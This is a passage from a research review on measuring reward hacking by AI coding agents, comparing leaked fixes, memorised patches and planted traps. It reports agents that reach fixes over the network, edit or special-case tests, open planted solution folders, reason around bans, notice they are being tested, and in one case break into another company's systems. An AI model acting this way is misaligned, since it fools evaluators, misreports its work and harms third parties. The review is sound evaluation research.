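The study can't establish that cause because Gui observed only finished models. He had no access to their training environments and couldn't compare two copies of a model that differed only in whether their training had leaked. Other explanations also fit his observations. Human programmers routinely check whether somebody has already fixed a bug, and a model could have picked up that habit from their writing. A model might also look for an existing fix because it has a general ability to try many approaches.

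Developers' reports provide more direct evidence. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in repositories from which the developers had removed the branches, tags and links to GitHub that usually expose later commits. Late in training, the agent found new ways to get the fix, trying to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download the history separately. Because agents also need the internet for documentation and packages, the developers kept access open but blocked commands that combined a repository's address with a network tool, and told the agent when a command was blocked. They then read trajectories and found that the behaviour had almost disappeared.

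Xiaomi saw the problem in an experiment where it trained an older model, Qwen3-32B, in SWE-bench sandboxes with the leak still open. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that models in such sandboxes tend to earn rewards by looking at future commits. The developers tracked this by counting suspicious phrases in the trajectories. This measure is crude because one of the phrases is a routine command for viewing a project's history, and Gui treats using that command as honest.

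These reports make Gui's explanation credible, at least for some models. They also contrast with Zhang's experiment, in which many wrong programs were rewarded for passing weak tests, but small models did not learn to exploit those tests. The results may differ partly because the wrong programs earned no more than correct ones, whereas a model that copies a fix can earn a reward on a task it would otherwise fail. The Qwen and Xiaomi models were also much larger and had repositories to search.

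Yet none of this shows that a model trained only in sealed environments wouldn't search, and cleaning up the environments may not be enough to prevent it. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. The developers responded by removing later commits, adding training data meant to discourage hacking, attacking their own environments to find leaks and auditing runs throughout training. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, from the same series, still tried to reach the original FFmpeg code over the network in Gui's tests. It might have tried more often without those measures, but nobody has published that comparison.

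### What a sealed leak can measure

The historical fix meets several conditions for measuring propensity to cheat better than the other natural traps do. The tasks have honest solutions, which agents find most of the time. Looking up a fix leaves clear traces in the trajectory, unlike a lucky pass on a weak test. When agents can reach the fix, the opportunity to cheat is real and easy to find, but their scores then mix programming ability with search ability.

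Blocking internet access corrects the score, and the results from Ludwig and colleagues suggest that researchers can still measure how prone models are to taking shortcuts. Each of the three models attempted shortcuts about as often with the internet off as with it on. With the internet on, between 72% and 88% of the SWE-bench Multilingual runs with an attempt contained a shortcut that helped, depending on the model. For these models, the number of attempts in a sealed sandbox was a good guide to how often they would try when the answer was available. It was a much poorer guide to how far they would go, because agents search more widely after their first attempts fail.

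The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are a reason not to apply this to every model. Gui takes its clean record as a sign that recent Claude models have overcome the reward hacking reported in earlier ones, but Jain found the same model copying published fixes in most of its successful runs. Gui blocked network access but counted failed attempts to reach the network, so the block doesn't explain the difference. The setups also differed in other ways. Jain's agents ran at maximum effort and had to produce working code, while Gui's only had to propose a fix, and the two used different tasks and prompts. Any of these differences could matter, and a clean record in one sandbox without network access doesn't show that a model won't copy a published fix when it can reach one.

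The ordinary prompts in Ludwig and colleagues' experiment neither allowed nor banned looking up the fix, so a high rate of attempts under those prompts doesn't show that the models are willing to break a rule. The hacking puzzles had the same problem.

When a test uses an old bug, the agent can also discover that a fix already exists. In one of Cursor's runs, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system, but that copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent worked out that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

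## What do memorised fixes do to the measurement?

Nearly all the shortcuts that still worked in Ludwig and colleagues' sealed sandboxes relied on what the models remembered from training. Unlike run-time leakage, this contamination remains in any sandbox, because what a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Keeping SWE-bench itself out of the training data wouldn't stop a model from memorising the fixes, because the model can also learn about them from sources such as bug reports, corrected files, new tests and release notes. Django's current code, for example, still contains many of the fixes that the project adopted years ago, so a model trained on it has probably seen the answers to many SWE-bench tasks.

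### Evidence that models remember

In an early test, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't see the repository, so they shouldn't have been able to answer. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks. On 245 similar tasks from popular projects outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and pandas, the best reported score was 53%, though the paper's chart shows two models at 55% and 56%. The gap was no smaller when the researchers left out issues that mentioned a file path or an import.

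A model could name the right file without remembering the fix, just as someone who has worked on Django for years could guess which file handles logins. A better comparison uses 217 newer issues from the same projects as SWE-bench. According to the chart, o3 scored 59% on these, close to its 55% on the projects outside SWE-bench. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the old tasks rather than from knowing those projects well, although the newer issues may also involve newer files.

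Liang and colleagues also tested for memorised code by showing models only the lines just before each change in the reference patch and asking them to continue. The models exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 11.7% to 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest rate. Many fixes change only a line or two, so some of these matches may be good guesses, and the researchers report no comparison with newer tasks.

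OpenAI's February 2026 probe was more aggressive. For each SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the reference patch and the tests, then had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task beyond what the question had supplied, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. Staff then reviewed the published examples by hand. All three models questioned reproduced a reference patch or the exact wording of a task description for at least some tasks.

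One example is a Django bug in which the login function made a pointless database query when it received no username. GPT-5 gave the task's number and part of the issue's title. GPT-5.2 named the file, the class and the method. It also wrote the exact condition the fix added, which ends the function early if the username or password is missing.

OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition too early. Django's function checks whether the username was passed under another name, such as "email", before applying the condition. GPT-5.2's version applies the condition first, so it would reject a login that passed the email address under that other name, even with the right password. The model reproduced the distinctive part of the fix from memory, but it would still have had to understand the code to place it correctly.

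The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code that a fix had deleted from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The model could have learned those lines from an earlier version of the project without seeing the fix. GPT-5 had also told Claude what the fix was for when it asked the question.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of tasks the models remembered. Its probe shows what a determined questioner can extract, which may be more than an agent recalls while working. But there is some evidence of recall in ordinary runs, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including the one whose tests require the unmentioned edit_only parameter. Using the same probe, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

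Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the share of tasks on which models show recall. Human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, starting with the most general. After each answer, they checked whether it contained correct details that they hadn't yet revealed. Every model tested showed some evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests.

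The 18% is more useful than the 65%, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. General knowledge of a famous project might explain that, and the researchers don't report the same test on new tasks.

### Taking away the familiar names

To test whether recalling a fix raises agents' scores, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, which disguises a repository without changing what its code does. It rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders the definitions within files and rewrites the code near the bug in an equivalent form. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The system translates the agent's commands back into the original names, so they still run on the real project. The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the bug was still there and the regression tests still passed.

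All four models solved fewer tasks in the disguised repositories, and they took many more actions:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 81% |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others, because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. For the other three models, the researchers also tested each change separately. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made almost no difference.

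New names could make a task harder even for an agent with no memory of it. The name "QuerySet" hints at what the code does, while its replacement, "LedgerSuite", is misleading. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise.

That is reassuring, but it's a small test of one model. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would have left 14 or 15 successes instead of 19, a difference that random variation could easily hide. The number of actions is better evidence. It rose by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones.

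Even so, the drops measure familiarity in general, not just memorised fixes. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, then submitted the same patch both times. The agent may not have remembered the fix, since knowing where things are in Django's code would have saved it most of the searching.

### What recall does to a trap

An agent that has memorised a fix may have no need to cheat, which can make the measured cheating rate too low. Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, each with a shortcut that works, and the agent solves 18 of them from memory without cheating. If it cheats on 20% of the other 82, that is 16.4 tasks on average, so the measured rate is 16.4%, compared with 20% on the tasks it has to work out for itself.

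The error is bigger when the evaluator compares models. Another model with the same habits might have memorised 50 of the fixes, and its measured rate would be 10%. It would look more honest only because it had memorised more fixes.

The evaluator also has to decide whether using a remembered fix is cheating. Gui treats it as honest work, while Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut. If the evaluator counted all 18 remembered fixes as cheating, the first model's rate would be 34.4%, more than double the original figure, with no change in its behaviour.

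The assumption that agents never hack tasks they remember is there only to simplify the arithmetic. Researchers have shown that models recall fixes and sometimes use them during a run, but no published study appears to compare how often agents cheat on tasks they remember and tasks they don't. The idea that recall lowers the cheating rate is an inference, supported by Roth and colleagues, who found that agents usually hack more when puzzles are harder.

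A partly memorised benchmark could instead raise the measured rate of cheating. In Gui's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had fixed a bug and tried to download their version. A model that remembers that a fix exists, but not its details, may be more likely to look for a shortcut than one that remembers nothing.

An agent may also remember the flaw that makes a task hackable. The edit_only case shows that a model can recall what a hidden test requires without seeing it, and the highest level of recall in Chen and colleagues' test includes details of the tests. An agent with that knowledge could write code that handles only the inputs a weak test uses. Researchers have also published many exploits for public benchmarks, and later models may learn those. A spontaneous hack would then partly reflect what the model had read about the benchmark. This is plausible, but the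 published audits don't seem to contain a clear case of an agent using a remembered flaw to cheat.

The Django login task that GPT-5.2 recalled was also one of the 11 tasks with weak tests that Rajan tried to repair in the June 2026 version of the audit. One model might pass it with the remembered fix, another with a wrong patch that the tests accept, and a third by working out a correct fix, but a table of scores would show all three only as passes.

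Rajan's first version also found that 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed flagged tasks about 14 percentage points more often than unflagged tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult. Rajan attributes this gap to weak tests. But the comparison adjusted only for those ratings, so some of the gap could be due to models remembering the flagged tasks better.

Finally, an agent may recognise the benchmark, as GPT-5.2 did when it mentioned hidden tests. None of these recall experiments measured how such evaluation awareness affects cheating.

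### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to use issues newer than the model. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic system for collecting them. Starting from about 450,000 pull requests, the system produced 21,336 usable Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. The benchmark uses 294 of these, and its public leaderboard marks any result that includes issues from before the model's release.

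Models scored much lower on the new tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324, for example, solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the tasks from March and April 2025. Contamination may explain part of this, but the new tasks could also be harder or less clear. Comparing two versions of the same model partly avoids that problem. DeepSeek-V3-0324 beat its December 2024 predecessor by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but did not beat it on the March and April tasks. But it was ahead by 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025, so the pattern is far from conclusive.

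The main drawback of collecting tasks automatically is lower quality. Human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified, but Badertdinov and colleagues had too many tasks to review by hand, so they trained a model to imitate the reviewers' judgements. The model predicted whether an issue was clear with 79% accuracy, but 80% of the issues in the check had the same label, so always giving that label would have done just as well. It was right about whether the tests were fair 67% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unclear or unsolvable.

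Such defects are a nuisance for most benchmarks, but an evaluator looking for natural traps can use them if someone finds out where they are. New issues also keep the historical setting intact, since the bug, the code and the tests all come from real work. But the fix becomes public as soon as the project adopts it, so the evaluator still has to block network access, and a model released a few months later may have learned the fix.

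Private code protects a task for longer and can be just as authentic. SWE-Bench Pro includes tasks from commercial code as well as public projects. But private code is hard to obtain. When Toptal, a company that connects freelance engineers with clients, commissioned new tasks for its own benchmark, it banned its engineers from using any employer's or client's code. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks, so they can't judge whether the agent had an honest way to pass or whether its solution was really a hack.

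Disguising an old repository keeps the historical bug and its tests, and the evaluator can generate a new disguise for every run. But the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment used 2.4 to 3.6 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) on disguised tasks, which makes each run more expensive. The researchers measured the disguise's effect on scores but didn't repeat their recall test on the disguised tasks, so it is also uncertain how much the disguise reduces recall. And the agent no longer sees the software as people wrote it. If an agent cheats more often in a disguised Django, the reason may be that it can no longer recall the answer, or that strange names and long searches have made the work more frustrating.

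The most thorough remedy is to have engineers write new tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI described this as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. In July, after finding many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that went into Toptal's benchmark. Thirty-nine engineers contributed tasks for codebases they knew well. They could not use any bug that somebody had already fixed in public. Each engineer wrote the request, a solution and a grader, and a senior engineer checked the result. The final 100 tasks came from only 17 of the engineers. The researchers compared every task with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

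Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 of the tasks private and expect the other 24 to end up in training data eventually. Nearly all of the private tasks concern public projects, and they acknowledge that models have probably learned from that code. An agent may therefore be familiar with the repository even though it has never seen the solution.

New tasks also lack much of what made old bugs attractive as traps. The code is real, but the request, the solution and the grader were made for the benchmark. The engineers also worked to remove the kinds of flaw that an evaluator of natural traps looks for. For 30 of the tasks, they wrote patches that cheat, for example by editing the tests or recognising the graded inputs, and made sure the grader rejected them. Accidental flaws can still get through, as the audits of DeepSWE's handwritten tests show, but they would be mistakes by benchmark builders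 rather than ones that programmers had made and lived with in a working project.

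## Are real flaws more realistic temptations than planted ones?

In the jq task that Jain describes, the bug was real, and nobody had planted the newer copy of the program that revealed that a fix existed. The copy was there only because the people who prepared the sandbox built it after the fix came out. The task still looked artificial, even though every part of it came from real software.

"Realistic" can mean that the flaw resembles those found in ordinary work, that the agent has no reason to suspect a test, or that the agent's behaviour in the trap predicts what it does for real users. A trap can do well on one of these and badly on another. Most of the controlled experiments use planted traps, so their results provide the baseline that real flaws would have to improve on.

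### What planted traps have caught

*ImpossibleBench* takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In some tasks, a language model changes one expected answer, for example from the correct 2 to 3. In others, it keeps the correct test and adds one that conflicts with it. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered task that the reference patch or an empty patch could still pass.

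The agents could read and edit the tests, submit up to ten times, and see which tests failed. The prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing special cases for the tested inputs. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks.

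On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt, and it was lowest when the prompt told the model to stop and explain. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible on these tasks. Some of the cheating under that prompt may have been an attempt to make sense of a bad instruction.

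*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) also used LiveCodeBench, but most of its 154 hard problems have an honest solution that passes the tests. The agent works in a folder containing the problem, most of the tests and the script that runs them. It can edit everything there, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or change the script.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents rarely reward hacked. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so on one problem, Google's Gemini CLI on one, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, on three. On 20.7% of the problems, Claude Code also submitted a heuristic solution, which works for many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues count these solutions as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking.

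The shortcuts in Thaman's benchmark look more like oversights in a real project, such as a leftover index file or a checker that never opens the model it is supposed to check. Each task has six steps, and some runs chain several of them so that later steps depend on earlier results. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, whose later training consisted of reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that training caused the difference, although the two training processes also differed in other ways. Models that almost never exploited shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

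*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* adds an "admin" folder, containing the reference solution and the tests, to the sandbox of each of 89 command-line tasks. Software in the sandbox records every time the agent opens or changes one of these files. Five agents attempted each task under five prompts, the ordinary one and four that disclosed progressively more about the trap, which produced 2,225 trajectories. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

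| Model | Ordinary prompt | Vague warning about a vulnerability | Warning about an information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
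| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The researchers consider the vague warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask an agent not to hack but can't list flaws that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, perhaps because it inferred from the warning that there was something to find. In one task under the strictest prompt, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the ban covered reading them but might not cover running them.

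The rates in the first column are weaker evidence of dishonesty. The paper describes a note in the folder as telling agents not to explore it, but the note only lists what the folder contains, so an agent that opened the folder broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, which an employer might be happy with.

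In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), the shortcut is in the data. The agent builds a statistical model and tries to get the best score on a public test set. In one task, records from the same user or device appear in both the training and test data. The agent can look up what it already knows about that source instead of learning a general pattern, but if it does, it scores far worse on new sources. Two AI judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

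Prasad and colleagues had another model read the hacked runs, and for six of the seven agents it found signs of awareness in at least 88% of them. This suggests that the high rate is not mostly due to honest mistakes, though they are a common cause of data leaks of this kind.

Planted traps can also fail to elicit cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. The problem descriptions contain hints about each exploit, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. During reinforcement learning on these problems, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

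EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally capable of hacking, each finding about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look. Their propensity to hack without that request differed greatly, with GPT-OSS still exploiting about 25% and Qwen below 5%.

The newest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) outlines a setup of 11 environments with five repeats of each variant, and reports a top rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

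In the one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that has to free up space in a shared store of build files deletes a large file that another team is still using. That is closer to recklessness than to fooling a grader, so Gray Swan's idea of cheating may be broader than that of the other benchmarks. Without access to the scenarios, outsiders can't check whether every task had an honest solution or how obvious the shortcuts were.

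### The same models in a different order

If the benchmarks all measured one general tendency to cheat, they should rank models in a similar order. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested this by running four of its five models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie as well. Each of the four hacked 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four when the answers were in a folder, but the least on ImpossibleBench.

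The two older benchmarks can do little to separate these models because the rates are so close to the maximum and minimum. Still, the reversal for GLM-5.2 suggests that writing code to satisfy a contradictory test and opening a leaked solution are separate tendencies. The researchers describe the first as almost a reflex for capable coding models.

Even the same kind of trap can produce different results in another setting. In Roth and colleagues' text games, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a hidden solution file in 7.2% of trajectories, but it hacked more often than any other model in the terminal tasks. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden file in those games, but it exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 28% of trajectories. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

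Prompts also have uneven effects. A specific ban nearly eliminated hacking for four of the five models in the terminal tasks, but a rule that named the relevant kinds of data leak barely helped in Prasad and colleagues' experiment. An agent may find it easier to rationalise breaking a rule about statistical methods, because how dubious a method is is a matter of degree, whereas opening a folder is a single act that the agent can easily recognise and avoid.

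Researchers also calculate the rates differently. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass anything would otherwise look honest. But this method would exclude attempts like those Gabor and colleagues saw, in which Claude Code copied a few expected answers into its solution and still failed the visible tests. A difference between two published rates can therefore come from the trap, the prompt or the calculation rather than from the models.

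### What planting a trap makes possible

A designer who plants a trap knows where it is, so in the terminal tasks a log of file accesses is enough to catch an agent, without a person or an AI judge interpreting its behaviour. The designer can also change one thing at a time. Those researchers could attribute the drop from 34.5% to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to one added instruction, because the tasks and the trap stayed the same.

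Natural traps rarely let an evaluator change one feature of a task while holding the others fixed. When an agent hacks one SWE-bench task and not another, the tasks differ in difficulty, the kind of flaw, how visible the flaw is and how well the model remembers the project. An evaluator also can't get more natural examples of a rare type on demand. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to collect records of AI research agents hacking. The agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and their hacks were of only a few types, such as making up results or choosing the luckiest random seeds. The researchers found 41 trajectories with natural hacks and inserted artificial hacks into 128 others.

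Planting a trap doesn't remove a task's existing accidental flaws. The file log in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* detects only the planted hacks, so an agent that exploits a task's own weak verifier is counted as honest, and the reported hacking rates are lower bounds. The researchers reduced this problem by starting from a release in which the maintainers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks. In djinn, accidental flaws instead caused honest work to be counted as hacking. Many of the apparent hacks in one training run were honest but buggy attempts that the exploitable verifier accepted because its tests were too thin.

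Natural traps are attractive mainly because they don't depend on a designer's imagination. A planted answer file only tests whether agents open answer files. *Maco-RL* describes models finding unplanned shortcuts in version history and leftover files. A designer could have planted these shortcuts, but only after learning that agents use them.

Natural traps also avoid a pattern that an agent might learn to recognise. In the terminal tasks, all 89 sandboxes contain the same folder with the same note. A model trained on the published environments could learn to stay out of folders called "admin" without otherwise changing its behaviour.

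### Does the flaw look ordinary?

Flaws that nobody planted can still be unrealistic temptations. Many of the best-documented ones exist only because somebody turned old software into a benchmark. The sandbox may, for example, include future commits that contain the fix, which a programmer working on the bug at the time wouldn't have had. CAISI's definition of solution contamination covers information beyond what would be available in the realistic setting that the evaluation imitates, and by that standard these commits are unrealistic.

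Looking up a fix online is more ordinary, because programmers often work with old versions of software whose bugs somebody has since fixed. Copying the fix may then be what the user wants. It is cheating in a test only because the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can solve the problem itself.

Weak tests are the most convincing natural traps by this measure, since real projects are full of them. But some planted flaws are just as familiar. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that one of the most common leaks in the scientific fields it surveyed was training and test data drawn from shared sources. An agent doing statistical work is much more likely to encounter that flaw than a Git history that contains future commits.

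The timing of the hacks also hints at how natural a trap is. In the terminal tasks with the vague warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. In the trajectories that Zheng and colleagues labelled, which mostly involve accidental flaws, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through. An agent can come across the planted folder while looking around its workspace, before it has had any trouble with the task, whereas many accidental flaws take more work to find. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and some of the hacks in Zheng and colleagues' collection were elicited. But it suggests that the folder mostly tests whether an agent will use an answer it stumbles on, rather than whether it will look for one when stuck.

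### Does the agent suspect a test?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The request may be very unlike what people currently ask models to do, or the sandbox may look wrong. To tell these apart, the researchers ran tasks from real use inside the evaluation's setup, so that only the surroundings changed.

A request taken from a real bug report should seem realistic because fixing bugs is an everyday task, although a model may recognise a famous old issue. Realistic surroundings are harder to create. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared 50 real transcripts with simulated sessions that opened with the same first messages. One technique made the simulations more realistic for all four models tested and another did so for three, but combining them didn't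 reliably help. A significant gap between the simulated and real sessions remained, even though the tasks were the same.

Those sessions were simulations, whereas a SWE-bench sandbox runs real code, so the gap may be smaller there. But real code can contain inconsistencies too, as the jq task shows. The agent in that task concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, which isn't quite the same as concluding that it was being tested. A developer working on an old branch could notice the same mismatch. Jain argues more broadly that stronger models can sometimes infer that they are in an evaluation, especially when the task comes from a public repository's history.

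Planted traps can make it at least as obvious as real flaws do that a task is a test. The note in the terminal tasks says the files are there to validate "benchmark tasks", so an agent that reads it learns that it is in a benchmark. ImpossibleBench's planted contradictions may also look suspicious, although the audits of SWE-Bench Pro found some contradictions there that arose by accident.

OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. It isn't obvious whether this awareness makes agents behave better or worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction of the conditions behind the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, in which agents often said that the task looked like a test, most commonly of whether they would make up data when the task was impossible. An agent that believes this has a reason to behave well. But in one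 run, GLM 5.2 decided that it was in a constructed test of its capabilities, which encouraged it to try creative hacks outside the scope of the task.

The researchers don't think awareness of being tested was the main cause of the behaviour they saw. They also point out that OpenAI's agents recognised ExploitGym during the real incident. Those agents correctly believed they were in a test, and they broke into another company's systems anyway. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss a hack just because the agent said the task was artificial.

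These studies suggest that agents can recognize both natural and planted traps, but none measures whether agents suspect the natural ones less often.

### Does the behaviour predict real use?

How realistic a trap looks is not a reliable guide to whether it gives the right forecast. Researchers can check a forecast by predicting how often a model will misbehave and comparing the prediction with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. They argue that replaying realistic conversations gives better estimates of how often misbehaviour occurs than traditional evaluations do, partly because traditional test suites may cover too few of the ways people use a model.

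No published study appears to have checked a coding trap of either kind in this way. The OpenAI data also left out conversations with file attachments, so we may learn little from it about agents that spend hours working in a repository.

User reports give some idea of what goes wrong in practice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public complaints about AI agents collected by the website Reward Hacking in the Wild. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering, compared with 43.4% as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because there is no count of the sessions that went well. They probably also miss the most successful hacks, since users who believe the work is finished have no reason to complain.

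Most of the benchmarks also test one agent on one task, while real agents increasingly share work or carry on from one task to the next. In Roth and colleagues' text games, some agents kept their memory across ten games in a row, and once an agent had hacked, it almost always hacked again.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating also spreads between agents. The 17 preregistered experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A benchmark that tests agents alone could therefore badly underestimate cheating in teams, even if its flaws are realistic.

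### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given the same agents both natural and planted traps, with the same kind of shortcut in tasks of similar difficulty. The claim that real flaws are better temptations sounds plausible but is therefore untested.

The closest evidence comes from EvilGenie, where nine of the 154 problems unintentionally have flawed tests, inherited from LiveCodeBench. Some accept only one of several correct answers, and others contradict the problem statement. On these problems, the three commercial agents copied expected answers into their code in nine of 27 attempts. On the 145 problems with sound tests, they hacked in five of 435 attempts, or about 1%.

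That is a big difference, but it doesn't show that natural flaws are more tempting. The agents could edit the tests and copy the answers in every problem, but in the flawed problems an honest solution often couldn't pass. The rate may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers identified two of the nine problems while reviewing runs, mainly ones that looked like hacks. Some of the cases are also debatable, because when a test accepts only one arbitrary answer out of several correct ones, copying that answer may be the only way to pass.

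ImpossibleBench creates the same kind of conflict on purpose, and agents often cheat there too when the prompt doesn't clearly tell them to stop. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that an agent's behavior depends more on whether honest work can pass than on whether the flaw was accidental.

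## How can an evaluator tell cheating from honest work?

Programmers often read a project's history to find out when a bug appeared or why somebody wrote a line a certain way. An agent that does the same may be investigating the bug, or it may be looking for the commit that fixed it. Researchers define cheating differently, so the same run can count as honest in one study and as cheating in another.

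Suppose an agent is working on an old bug in a sandbox with no later commits. It uses a common command to list the commits on every branch and finds nothing useful. It then writes the project developers' fix from memory and passes the tests.

Gui would call this run honest. He accepts the listing of commits because the command is a standard tool and does not directly target any later commits it reveals. He accepts the model's recall of code because the model had that knowledge before the run began. Ludwig and colleagues would label the run a successful shortcut, because they tell their judges to treat listing every commit as an attempt to find later ones, and acting on remembered code as cheating.

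In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a third rule to check a small coding agent they trained at Microsoft. They count reading the repository's history as cheating only if the agent obtains material from after the base commit that is relevant to the same issue.

| What the agent does | Gui | Ludwig and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads commits from before the base commit | Honest | Honest | Honest |
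| Lists commits on all branches, finds nothing useful | Honest | Attempted cheating | Worth a review, but not cheating |
| Writes a fix it remembers from training | Honest | Cheating | No category for this |
| Tries to download the fix and fails | Cheating | Attempted cheating | Cheating, but ineffective |

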